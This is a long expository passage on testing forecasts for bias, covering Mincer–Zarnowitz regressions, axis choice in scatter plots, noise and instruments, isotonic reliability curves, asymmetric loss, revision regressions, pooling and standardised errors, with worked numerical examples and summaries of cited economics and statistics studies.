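Real applications often have little more data. Belongia (1988), in *Are Economic Forecasts by Government Agencies Biased? Accurate?*, tested forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment for 1976 to 1987 by the CBO and the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. None of the six F-statistics exceeded 0.5, and a finding of bias required 4.10, so Belongia concluded that both agencies' forecasts were unbiased. But twelve annual forecasts give such a test little power to detect bias. A regression on a longer series of the Council's inflation forecasts, going back to 1962,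 did show bias, with the Council too optimistic about inflation. Some of the early numbers in that series are less certain, because another researcher had inferred them from verbal descriptions.

In *Testing for Bias in Forecasts for Independent Multinomial Outcomes*, Franses and Paap (2025) extended the test to forecasts that assign probabilities to several categories, such as the four brands of cracker a household might buy. They found no bias in a model's forecasts of 136 purchases.

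### Levels and changes

A strong trend can make poor forecasts look good on the plot. If national income grows every year, even a crude forecaster will give higher numbers for later years, and the points will stretch along the diagonal. Plotting predicted changes against actual changes is a harder test.

Mincer and Zarnowitz tested business forecasts of the US economy for 1953 to 1963. The slopes of outcomes against forecasts were between 0.93 and 0.96 for the levels of national product and consumption, and between 0.50 and 0.77 for the annual changes in both. Part of the drop came from the data, since forecasters did not know the current level exactly when they predicted the change from it. The errors were also related to past levels, so the forecasters had not used all the information in those levels.

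### A zero mean error with a tilted line

Economists often describe the joint test as a test of unbiasedness, but it demands more than a zero mean error. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, pointed out that a = 0 and b = 1 is a sufficient condition for unbiasedness but not a necessary one. Averaging the error equation gives the reason:

mean error = a + (b − 1) × mean forecast

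The mean error is zero whenever a = (1 − b) × mean forecast, and many pairs of a and b satisfy that. If the forecaster in the example had lowered every forecast by 1.5, the mean error would be zero, but the slope would still be 0.76 and the intercept would be 4.19. With enough forecasts of this kind, the joint test would reject the forecasts even though they were right on average.

A rejection therefore does not show that the forecasts were too high or too low overall. The analyst must check the mean error and the slope separately to see which condition failed.

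### Why forecasts go on the horizontal axis

Putting outcomes on the horizontal axis and regressing the forecasts on them gives a different line. The covariance is the same, but the slope is now the covariance divided by the variance of the outcomes. In the example, the slope becomes 251 / 226.5 = 1.11 instead of 0.76.

The two slopes measure different things. The swapped slope of 1.11 suggests that the forecaster exaggerated differences by about a tenth, while the original regression implies that differences between forecasts should shrink by about a quarter. The product of the two slopes is R², the share of the outcomes' variance that the fitted line accounts for, which is 0.84 here. If R² had been 0.6 and the original slope still 0.76, the swapped slope would have been 0.79. An analyst comparing that with 1 would have concluded that the forecasts differed too little from one another, when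 in fact they differed too much.

Mincer and Zarnowitz put the forecast on the horizontal axis because it is the predictor and comes first. A user with a forecast of 28 wants to know what outcome to expect and must decide how far to trust the forecast before the outcome is known.

The swapped plot finds fault even with ideal forecasts. Suppose a café forecasts 90 customers for half its days and 110 for the other half, and unpredictable weather then adds or removes 10 customers with equal probability. The forecasts are as good as they can be. After a forecast of 90 the average is 90, and after a forecast of 110 it is 110. Now sort the same days by outcome:

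| Customers | Share of days | Average forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 25% | 110 | +10 |

Sorting the days by outcome also sorts them by luck, since the 120-customer days are exactly the busy days with good weather. This makes the café seem to over-predict its quiet days and under-predict its busy ones, but no manager could have removed these errors in advance.

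The general result takes two steps. Write each outcome as the forecast plus a surprise that is unrelated to the forecast. The covariance between error and outcome then equals the variance of the surprise, which is always positive unless the forecasts are perfect. Dividing by the variance of the outcomes gives the slope of the error on the outcome, which is 1 − R². In a linear setting:

average error at a given outcome = (1 − R²) × (outcome − mean outcome)

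Lee and Chen (2026) derive this formula for ordinary regression in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, with the opposite sign because they subtract the outcome from the prediction. At the café R² is 0.5, so the average error at 120 customers is 0.5 × 20 = 10, as in the table. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is less predictable. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) mentions the extreme case of a predictor that always gives the average. This predictor is unbiased, but it under-predicts every value above the average and over-predicts every value below it.

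Ideal forecasts also usually predict smaller changes than those that occur, because they leave out the surprises and so vary less than the outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz found that forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in national product. The lower variance of ideal forecasts does not explain this well, because in six of the nine sets of forecasts they examined in detail, the predicted changes varied more than the actual ones. They attributed the underestimates mainly to cautious forecasts of growth.

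### The dispute over the axes

Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, reviewed the ecology literature and found no consensus on whether predictions or observations belong on the x-axis. They argued that regressing predictions on observations is incorrect because it adds a spurious effect to both the slope and the intercept.

Their simulation added normal noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the numbers 1 to 60 to create observations, then fitted a line to these observations to produce predictions. Regressing observations on predictions gave a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, as it always does when a least-squares line is tested on the data used to fit it. Regressing predictions on observations gave slopes from about 0.4 to 0.8 and intercepts from 9 to 19. *to age or not to age* (2019), a blog post, gives code for a version that uses the original numbers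 as predictions instead of a line fitted to the observations, which removes the circularity.

Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, argued instead for putting observations on the horizontal axis. They showed that the swapped slope in the simulation follows from a formula, which gives 0.56 on average, and called the conclusion an artefact of the set-up. They then ran a deliberately poor model of the Zwalm, a river in Belgium, for the first four months of 1994. The model clearly underestimated peak flows and tended to overestimate low ones. The fitted line showed these errors when observations were on the horizontal axis, but it was close to the diagonal when simulated flows were there, which made the model look fine.

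The formula does not refute Piñeiro and colleagues, since it is the artefact they were warning about. In the river example, a regression line close to the diagonal means only that stretching or shifting the simulated flows would not have improved them much. The model might still fail to predict the peaks. An engineer who needs artificial flow records with realistic floods has reason to reject such a model, but can find the problem by comparing the spread of simulated and observed flows. A plot used to judge whether forecasts are biased should have the forecast on the horizontal axis.

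### A correction for a fault that was not there

Researchers who estimate people's ages from brain scans constantly encounter this artefact. They interpret the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of fast or slow ageing, but the estimates are regularly too high for the young and too low for the old. Le, Kuplicki and colleagues (2018) show in *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* that the gap must correlate with age unless the prediction is perfect. They recommend including actual age in any analysis that relates the gap to another variable, such as body composition, which may itself change with age.

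*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* covers participants aged 7 to 20. The slope of estimated age on actual age was 0.77, and the study treated the shortfall from 1 as a bias to correct. But R² was 0.76, and ideal predictions with that R² would have given almost the same slope. The reported correlation of 0.87 implies that the slope of actual age on the original estimates was 0.87² / 0.77, or about 0.98, which is close to the ideal value of 1.

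After the correction, the average size of the errors fell from 1.55 to 1.41 years, and the correlation with age rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Rescaling the estimates linearly cannot change their correlation with age, so the correction must have used other information, most likely the participants' actual ages. Forecasters cannot correct their forecasts this way, because they would need to know the outcomes in advance.

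Lee and Chen instead force the slope of predictions on outcomes to equal 1 when they fit the model. This can help when the predictions stand in for the true values in a later analysis, but it would make forecasts worse. Stretching ideal forecasts until that slope is 1 divides their mean squared error by R², so at the café it would double.

### Noise in the forecast

Random noise in the forecasts also produces a slope below 1 on the correct plot, so such a slope does not always mean that the forecaster misjudged how much the outcome varies.

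Suppose the café's manager starts from the ideal forecast of 90 or 110 and adds or subtracts 5 on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, so the forecasts become 85, 95, 105 and 115. The average number of customers is still 90 after the two lower forecasts and 110 after the two higher ones. The hunches spread the forecasts out without bringing them closer to the outcomes, so the regression slope falls from 1 to 0.8.

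The size of the effect depends on how much of the forecasts' variance is noise:

estimated slope = true slope / (1 + variance of the noise / variance of the underlying forecast)

At the café the two variances are 25 and 100, which gives 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

Franses (2021), in *Testing bias in professional forecasts*, applied this reasoning to economists who take a forecast from a statistical model and then adjust it by judgement. To recover the slope for the underlying model, Franses used an instrumental variable, meaning a second variable that is related to the model forecast but not to the adjustment. The instrument was the consensus, the average of all the forecasters' predictions, in which individual adjustments should largely cancel out. The method, two-stage least squares, works as follows:

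1. Regress one forecaster's predictions on the consensus, and keep the fitted values. They contain only the part of the predictions that moves with the consensus.
2. Regress the outcomes on those fitted values.

The resulting slope equals the covariance of outcomes and consensus divided by the covariance of the individual's forecasts and consensus. For the café, where the consensus is always 90 or 110, both covariances are 100, so the slope is 1.

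Franses tested 15 forecasters' monthly predictions, made between 2000 and 2013, of the next year's US growth, inflation and unemployment. The table counts the forecasters whose 95% confidence interval included the ideal value:

| Quantity | Slope of 1, ordinary regression | Slope of 1, with instrument | Intercept of 0, ordinary regression | Intercept of 0, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
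| Inflation | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The inflation slopes improved the most. Oxford Economics' slope for growth rose from 0.30 to 1.05. In the median case for growth, the two slopes implied that the adjustments had 29% as much variance as the model forecasts. Franses concluded that professional forecasters were less biased than ordinary regression suggests. But the growth intercepts moved the other way, and Franses noted that the growth forecasts were usually too optimistic.

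The remedy works only if the forecasters' adjustments are independent. If they all become too optimistic at the same time, the consensus includes that optimism and no longer isolates the models. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because up to 168 monthly forecasts per person cover only 14 annual outcomes.

Franses also repeated the tests on month-to-month changes and again found less evidence of bias when using the instrument. Those results are hard to interpret because the outcome for a given year stays the same while forecasters revise their predictions of it each month, so even ideal forecasts would give a slope below 1.

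Whether to use the instrument also depends on what the analyst wants to judge. Someone who relies on the published forecast is exposed to its noise, so for them a slope of 0.8 is a real fault, and moving the forecasts towards their average would reduce the errors. An analyst would use the instrument to judge the quality of the model behind the forecast.

### From a straight line to a reliability curve

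A straight line cannot show a curved relationship between forecasts and outcomes. The usual alternative is isotonic regression, which fits a curve whose shape is constrained only by the assumption that the average outcome never falls as the forecast rises. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use it to draw reliability curves for point forecasts. The curve estimates the average outcome at each forecast level and should lie close to the diagonal if the forecasts are reliable.

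An algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators finds the curve. It sorts the points by forecast and treats each outcome as its own group. Whenever one group has a higher average than the next, it merges the two and gives both their combined average. It continues until no average is higher than the one after it. With five made-up points:

| Forecast | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
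| Outcome | 12 | 28 | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| After the first merger | 12 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 48 |
| After the second merger | 12 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 48 |

The outcomes fall from 30 to 20, so the algorithm first merges those two points at their average, 25. That is lower than the 28 before them, so it then merges all three points at (28 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 26. The resulting curve has the smallest sum of squared distances from the outcomes of any curve that never falls. For forecasts of the median, the algorithm uses the median of each group instead of the average.

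In the ten-forecast example, the curve has five steps, each covering two neighbouring forecasts:

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Height of the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 14 and 16 | 15 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| 18 and 20 | 19 | 17 | −2 |
| 22 and 24 | 23 | 21 | −2 |
| 26 and 28 | 27 | 24 | −3 |

The curve and the straight line both show over-prediction growing with the forecast. The curve has five levels for ten points, so it will follow a good deal of chance variation. Its much closer fit, with squared distances totalling 14.5 compared with 35.6 for the line, is therefore no reason to prefer it here.

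The curve is least reliable in small samples and at the ends of the range. In the five-point table, the first and last points never merged with their neighbours, so the curve at each end is a single raw outcome. If forecasts are far apart compared with their errors, no points merge and the curve passes through every one. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration but notes this overfitting in the tails. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) suggests checking the lowest and highest groups and merging them with their neighbours by hand if necessary. Large samples reduce the problem. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, correcting probabilities with a curve fitted to fresh data brings the calibration error under control as the sample grows.

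Gneiting and Resin interpret a flat stretch as a sign of unreliable forecasts, since the forecasts rise there and the outcomes do not. Chance also produces flat stretches, so they add a band showing how far the curve of a reliable forecaster might stray. For point forecasts, a computer can build the band by simulation:

1. Keep the forecasts, and add to each one an error drawn at random from a pool of residuals centred on zero. This creates artificial outcomes for which the forecasts are reliable.
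2. Fit the isotonic curve to the artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat many times, and at each forecast mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves.

Chance is a less likely explanation where the real curve leaves the band. The method assumes that the size of the errors does not depend on the forecast. If the points spread out more at some forecasts than at others, the band will be too narrow where the spread is widest, and ordinary scatter there can be mistaken for bias.

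## When predictable errors are not mistakes

The tests of bias described so far assume that the forecaster meant to state the mean or median, had the information that now makes the errors predictable, and was predicting the same figure that the analyst uses as the outcome. If any of these assumptions is false, good forecasts can fail the tests.

### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose a bakery loses $3 of profit for every loaf it is short and $1 for every loaf left unsold. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the baker makes as many loaves as the forecast. Baking one more loaf saves $3 if demand is above the forecast and wastes $1 if it is not. Let p be the probability that demand is at or below the forecast. Another loaf is worth baking until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

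3 × (1 − p) = 1 × p

The solution is p = 3/4, so the best forecast is the 75th percentile of demand. In general, when costs are proportional to the size of the error:

best percentile = cost of forecasting too low / (cost of forecasting too low + cost of forecasting too high)

On a bell curve, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or 106.7 loaves. The average error is then −6.7, and three errors in four are negative. Enough data would make both the t-test and the sign test significant. But if the baker removed the bias by forecasting 100, the average daily cost would rise from $12.70 to $16.00.

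A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error. It is asymmetric if it penalizes over-prediction and under-prediction of the same size differently. If an asymmetric penalty grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is an expectile, a version of the mean that weights errors above and below it unequally.

Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, give several examples of forecasts where an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. A company may fear losing customers more than paying for storage. Weather forecasters predict rain too often, perhaps because people resent a ruined picnic more than an unexpectedly sunny day.

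### Estimating the costs from the errors

An analyst who assumes that the forecaster used information well can infer the costs from the errors. With proportional costs, the share of negative errors estimates the percentile that the forecaster was stating. Six errors in the ten-forecast example are negative, so the estimate is 0.6, which implies that forecasting too low costs 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much as forecasting too high. This ratio is very imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.4 to 9, which includes both equal costs and the bakery's 3:1.

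With squared loss, the sizes of the errors matter too. The negative errors account for 19 of the 23 units of error, so the estimated ratio is 19 / 4 = 4.75. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the loss function the analyst assumes.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, applied the method to forecasts of government deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. For each of Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, 15 or 17 of the IMF's 20 current-year forecasts predicted too large a deficit. If the loss from an error is proportional to its size, this implies that the IMF treated a deficit larger than forecast as three to six times as bad as one smaller than forecast by the same amount. Tests that assumed the two errors were equally bad rejected efficient forecasting at the 5% level in 36 cases. When the ratio was free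 to vary, the tests rejected it in seven. Part of that drop is automatic, because a test that uses only the average error can't reject anything once the ratio is free.

Guler and colleagues estimated that the US Federal Reserve treats over-predicting growth as about 1.5 times as bad as under-predicting it. For a manufacturer of personal computers, they found that forecasting too low was about four times as costly as forecasting too high.

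### Can unequal costs excuse any bias?

An average bias alone cannot show that a forecaster made a mistake, because some cost ratio would always justify it. A second baker with equal costs who wrongly believes that demand averages 106.7 would make the same forecasts and the same errors as the first, and no analysis of those errors could distinguish them. *Interpretation and testing of point forecasts without directive* (Schmidt and Katzfuss, 2015) separates these two explanations for a departure from an unbiased forecast: the forecaster may have different costs from those the analyst assumed, or may misjudge the probabilities. The paper also shows that the errors cannot identify the loss function, even if the probabilities are right. Many loss functions lead to the same percentile, so an analyst can at best estimate which percentile or expectile the forecaster stated.

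Mistakes can also cancel an intended bias. If the first baker aimed for the 75th percentile but thought demand averaged 93.3, the forecast would be 100 and the average error would be zero.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) answer the objection in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* by using other information the forecaster had. Each piece of information gives its own estimate of the cost ratio, and the estimates should agree if the forecaster used all of it well. In the ten-forecast example, assuming squared costs, the five lowest forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3 and the five highest a ratio of 15. The J-test checks whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Here the statistic is about 1.5, well below the 5% critical value of 3.84, so a single ratio could still explain all ten errors.

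Elliott and colleagues applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters that began in 1968. Of 108 forecasters with at least 20 forecasts of output growth each, 90 under-predicted on average. Depending on the information used in the test, between 19 and 56 of them failed, at the 5% level, a joint test that they forecast efficiently and weighted over- and under-prediction equally. When the test allowed the weights to differ, the number of failures was mostly close to what chance would produce. The required asymmetry was modest, with over-prediction typically weighted between one and about two times as heavily as under-prediction. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power in samples this small, so passing it is weak evidence that the forecasters were efficient.

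Stricter tests are possible when the analyst knows something about how the outcomes behave. If the uncertainty is the same on every occasion and the loss depends only on the error, the best forecast is always the mean plus a fixed amount. Asymmetric loss can then explain a nonzero average error but not a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope that differs from 1. Patton and Timmermann develop such tests, replacing assumptions about the loss function with assumptions about the outcomes.

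If the uncertainty varies, a deliberate bias should vary with it. The first baker's over-prediction is 0.67 standard deviations, so it should halve on days when the standard deviation of demand is half as large. A baker who is too optimistic has no reason to make that adjustment.

Direct evidence about how much different errors hurt the forecaster is better still. Elliott and colleagues compared forecasters in a survey that records their employers. None of the six academics failed the joint test at the 10% level, compared with one of 12 industry economists and six of 15 bank economists. This fits the idea that academics have less reason to shade their forecasts, although the groups are tiny. An organisation that commissions forecasts can avoid much of the problem by asking explicitly for the mean or a full distribution.

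### When the forecast changes the outcome

Even a forecaster who minimises squared errors, and so treats over-prediction and under-prediction as equally bad, should sometimes make biased forecasts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that bias can be optimal when policy reacts to the forecast in a way the forecaster cannot fully predict.

In a made-up case, inflation will be 6% unless the central bank acts, and the bank is equally likely to do nothing or to lower inflation by as many percentage points as the forecast. If the forecast is 4%, inflation will be either 6% or 2%, which averages 4%, so the forecast is unbiased and its mean squared error is 4. If the forecast is 3.6%, inflation will be either 6% or 2.4%. Inflation then exceeds the forecast by 0.6 points on average, but the mean squared error is only 3.6. The lower forecast triggers a smaller reaction, which makes inflation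 more predictable.

The bias disappears if the forecaster knows how the bank will react. If the bank ignores the forecast, unpredictable policy makes the errors larger but does not bias them. An analyst could test this explanation by comparing forecasts that policymakers saw with forecasts they did not see.

### Regressing errors on revisions

Forecasters may also use information poorly. To check for this, an analyst can use forecasts of the same outcome made at two dates. The revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the regression is:

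error of the later forecast = a + b × revision + remainder

The forecaster knows the revision when issuing the later forecast, so the revision should not help predict that forecast's error. A constant bias affects only the intercept, a, so the regression helps distinguish a deliberate shift from poor use of information.

Suppose a shop forecasts December sales of 100, and then news arrives that justifies a forecast of 110. A cautious manager raises the forecast to only 105. The revision is +5 and the average error is also +5, so b is +1. An excitable manager raises it to 120. The revision is +20 and the average error is −10, so b is −0.5. A positive b therefore indicates under-reaction, and a negative b indicates over-reaction. If the manager always makes a fraction λ of the justified revision:

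b = (1 − λ) / λ

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, ran this regression on one-year-ahead forecasts from professional surveys, once with the average forecast and once with individual forecasts. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Quantity | b, average forecast | b, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| US inflation (GDP deflator), 1970–2020 | +1.12 (0.29) | −0.20 (0.07) |
| US consumer price inflation | +0.28 (0.23) | −0.29 (0.10) |
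| US output growth | +0.78 (0.26) | −0.19 (0.06) |
| Euro-area output growth | +0.62 (0.23) | +0.41 (0.17) |

For US inflation on the main measure, the average forecast moved too little, while individual forecasts moved too much. The excess movement in individual forecasts is statistically clear but small, since revisions account for only about 2% of the variation in individual errors. The euro-area forecasts, which begin in 2000, are an exception.

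### Why the signs differ

Average and individual forecasts can have opposite signs because forecasters have different information. Suppose everyone first forecasts 2% inflation, and each then receives a private signal equal to future inflation plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as inflation, the best new forecast is halfway between 2% and the signal.

When inflation is going to be 4%, the forecasters' signals average 4% because the noise cancels out. If each forecaster moves halfway from 2% to their own signal, the average forecast is 3%. The average revision and the average error are both +1, so b is +1 for the average forecast. No one made a mistake, because no one could see the average signal. For individual forecasters b is zero, because large upward revisions come partly from inflation and partly from noise, and moving halfway gives the signal the right weight.

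Now suppose everyone moves five-eighths of the way instead. Individuals over-react, and their b is −0.2. The average forecast still moves less than the full distance, so its b is +0.6. This simple model reproduces both of the main estimates for US inflation if forecasters give their signals a weight of 0.47 when the best weight is 0.38.

A positive coefficient for the average forecast is therefore not evidence that any forecaster under-reacted. Someone who relies on the average can still learn from the coefficient that the average usually needs to move further.

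The negative individual coefficient is harder to excuse, but it has several possible causes:

- Random noise in a forecast raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, which makes b negative.
- Forecasters may exaggerate their private information to stand out, because a contest rewards only the most accurate forecast.
- Less-informed forecasters may make large revisions to imitate better-informed ones.
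- Forecasters may believe that their private information is more precise than it is.

To narrow down these explanations, Broer and Kohlhas regressed individual errors on public information the forecasters had seen. In their models of noise and strategic behaviour, public information does not predict the errors, while in models of general over-reaction, forecasters over-react to all of it. Neither group of models fits the data, because forecasters over-reacted to past inflation and to the survey's previous average forecast but under-reacted to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate.

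Broer and Kohlhas propose that forecasters overrate their own information and underrate other people's. Published figures reflect what other people know and do, so these forecasters underrate the figures as evidence and react too little to them. But they also expect the figures to respond only weakly to news, so they read too much into any change. Either effect can dominate, depending on the figure.

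A single coefficient can also obscure a change over time. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) finds delayed over-reaction in survey forecasts of output, a pattern that standard models of under-reaction do not produce.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher knows how the data arise. In one design, participants see 40 past values of an artificial series and forecast the next two. Participants over-reacted most when shocks faded immediately, so that past values did not help predict future ones. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the experiment with a language model and found the same pattern. The model's b was −0.46 for these short-lived shocks and −0.26 for permanent ones.

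### Errors that were predictable only in hindsight

A regression over 50 years of data can produce a significant coefficient that nobody could have estimated reliably at the time, because it uses errors that forecasters had not yet made. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) therefore argues that evidence against rational forecasting must show that errors are predictable outside the data used to fit the regression. Many published regressions did poorly on this test and could not have improved forecasts in real time. One exception was the average bias in interest-rate forecasts.

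Unstable coefficients are one reason for such failures. The coefficient for average US inflation forecasts falls from 1.12 to 0.57 when Broer and Kohlhas use only data after 1992. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post about research with the economist Roman Frydman, reports that the survey's forecasters did not make the same inflation errors throughout 1970–2021.

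A simple way to check whether a forecaster could have corrected a bias at the time is to adjust each forecast by the average of earlier errors. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) includes a version that uses only the most recent errors. In the ten-forecast example, adding the average of all earlier errors to each of the last five forecasts would have reduced their root mean square error from 3.5 to 3.0. This suggests the forecaster could have learned from the bias, although five forecasts are a small sample.

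### Outcomes that change after publication

Statistical agencies revise many economic figures for years after first publishing them, so a forecast can be unbiased for one release and biased for another. If the first estimate of growth averages 2.0% and the final one 2.4%, someone who predicts the first estimate perfectly will seem to under-predict by 0.4 percentage points on average when an analyst compares the forecasts with the final figures.

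*Evaluating heterogeneous forecasts for vintages of macroeconomic variables* (Franses and Welz, 2018) compares seven releases of US growth figures for 1996 to 2013. The estimates for 2008 ranged from −0.28% to 1.23%. The joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test found bias in forecasts made in December of the year in question when they were compared with the first release (p = 0.012), but not when the same forecasts were compared with the latest release (p = 0.115).

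Forecasters may not all be predicting the same release, and surveys rarely record which one each forecaster is predicting. Franses and Welz replace each outcome with the range of its releases and each average forecast with the range of individual forecasts, then run the regression on these ranges. This allows for the uncertainty about the target but makes the estimates less precise. A simpler check is to repeat the test for each release to see whether the bias persists. Another is to study quantities that nobody revises, such as interest rates and exchange rates.

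### Pooling forecasters who differ

Combining several people's forecasts can hide biases or create false ones. Suppose the outcome is 8 in some years and 12 equally often. Anna always forecasts 2 too high, giving 10 and 14, while Ben always forecasts 2 too low, giving 6 and 10. An analyst could test these forecasts in three ways:

| Data in the regression | Mean error | Slope of outcomes on forecasts |
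|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster separately | −2 for Anna, +2 for Ben | 1 |
| All the forecasts pooled | 0 | 0.5 |
| The average forecast | 0 | 1 |

Both forecasters are biased, but their average forecast is perfect. Neither exaggerates the differences between years, although the pooled slope of 0.5 suggests that they do. Giving each forecaster a separate intercept, as Broer and Kohlhas do, raises the slope to 1.

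Pooling also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because a single surprise affects nearly every forecaster's error. Broer and Kohlhas therefore adjust their standard errors for correlation between forecasts from the same date and between forecasts by the same person.

These choices have affected published results. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) reviews earlier studies of inflation forecasts in which pooled data gave stronger evidence of bias than survey averages did. In another dispute, one study found that individual forecasts were generally unbiased, but a later one found that the forecasters differed too much for their forecasts to be pooled and that many were biased.

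Mitchell and Pearce tested named economists from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Of the 33 who had made at least 20 forecasts, seven had a significant average error at the 5% level when predicting the Treasury bill rate. Chance alone would produce about two if the economists' errors were independent of one another. Mitchell and Pearce also found signs that independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than those at financial institutions, possibly to attract publicity.

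## Dividing errors by the stated uncertainty

The tests of bias make little use of the uncertainty that a forecaster states. An error of −4 is ordinary if the stated standard deviation was 4 and alarming if it was 1. Dividing each error by its own stated standard deviation puts such errors on a common scale:

standardised error = (outcome − forecast) / stated standard deviation

On this scale the two errors are −1 and −4. Statisticians often call an error divided by its stated uncertainty a z-score. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) uses z-scores to check the uncertainties that chemists attach to calculated properties of molecules.

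If every forecast has the right mean and standard deviation, the standardised errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, even if they are not normally distributed. A variance above 1 points to over-confidence, and a variance below 1 points to overstated uncertainty. The square root of the variance shows how large the errors typically are relative to the stated uncertainty, so a variance of 4 means they are twice as large as the forecaster stated, and a variance of 0.25 means they are half as large.

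### Removing the bias first

Many analysts average the squared standardised errors and compare the result with 1. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has used a similar ratio of squared errors to stated variance. This average mixes bias with spread, just as the mean squared error does:

mean squared standardised error = (mean standardised error)² + variance of standardised errors

The stated standard deviation in the ten-forecast example is always 2, so the standardised errors are half the original ones: +0.5, −0.5, +1, −1.5, 0, −2, +0.5, −2.5, −1 and −2. Their squares sum to 19.25, a mean of 1.93. If the forecasts are right and the errors are independent and normal, the sum of squares follows a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and exceeds 18.31 in 5% of samples. The forecaster therefore looks over-confident.

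But the mean standardised error is −0.75, and its square accounts for 0.56 of the mean square of 1.93. The remaining 1.36 is the variance. The squared deviations from the mean add up to only 13.6. Estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom, so the 5% limit drops to 16.9, and the test no longer rejects the stated uncertainty (p = 14%).

Some of the remaining 13.6 may also be bias, because the forecasts in the example were too high mainly when they were high. The Mincer–Zarnowitz line allows for this, and it splits the total into three parts:

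| Source | Contribution to the total of 19.25 |
|---|---|
| Average error | 5.6 |
| Tilt of the fitted line | 4.7 |
| Scatter around the line | 8.9 |

With 8 degrees of freedom, the scatter is 1.1 per degree of freedom, close to the ideal value of 1. If the tilt is real, this forecaster's main fault is bias, and the stated standard deviation is about right. But the evidence for the tilt was fragile, and ten errors are too few to be sure. Even with only the average error removed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from 0.7 to 5.0, so the right standard deviation could be from 1.7 to 4.5.

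When the stated standard deviations vary, it matters whether the average is subtracted before or after dividing by them. Suppose a forecaster states standard deviations of 1 and 4 equally often, both correct, but forecasts 2 units too low on average in both cases. After dividing, the bias shifts half the standardised errors by 2 and the other half by 0.5. Subtracting the average shift of 1.25 leaves the two groups centred at 0.75 and −0.75, so the overall variance is 1.56 instead of 1. Subtracting the average error before dividing avoids this.

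### Heavy tails and small samples

The chi-squared test assumes normal errors, and it is sensitive to that assumption. In a large sample whose true variance is 1, the standard error of the estimated variance is:

standard error = √((fourth moment − 1) / number of errors)

The fourth moment is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, so extreme errors dominate it. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The increase from 3 to 9 doubles the standard error. A chi-squared test for over-confidence at the 5% level would then reject a correct forecaster about a fifth of the time.

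Pernot simulated 1,000 errors of this heavy-tailed kind with correct stated uncertainties and got a variance of 0.894. A two-sided chi-squared test would have rejected those uncertainties, because 1,000 normal errors give a variance between 0.91 and 1.09 in 95% of samples.

Pernot instead recommends a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from the errors themselves:

1. Draw as many standardised errors as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
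2. Calculate the variance of the draw.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes 1, the stated uncertainty is probably wrong.

In the simulation, the bootstrap range was 0.8 to 1.0, so it just reached the correct value. Pernot's version also adjusts the range for skewness. If forecasts overlap in time, the analyst should draw blocks of successive errors instead of single ones to preserve the correlation between errors.

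The bootstrap is also limited because it can't draw an error more extreme than those in the sample. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) tested it on simulated samples of 5,000 errors with correct uncertainties. With the heaviest tails, the 95% ranges included the correct value only 65% of the time.

Small samples have the same problem. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) gives a quick substitute for the bootstrap that estimates the fourth moment from the sample. For the ten-forecast example, this method produces an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, much narrower than the chi-squared interval of 0.7 to 5.0. The narrower interval is misleading, because it is narrower only because none of the ten errors was extreme.

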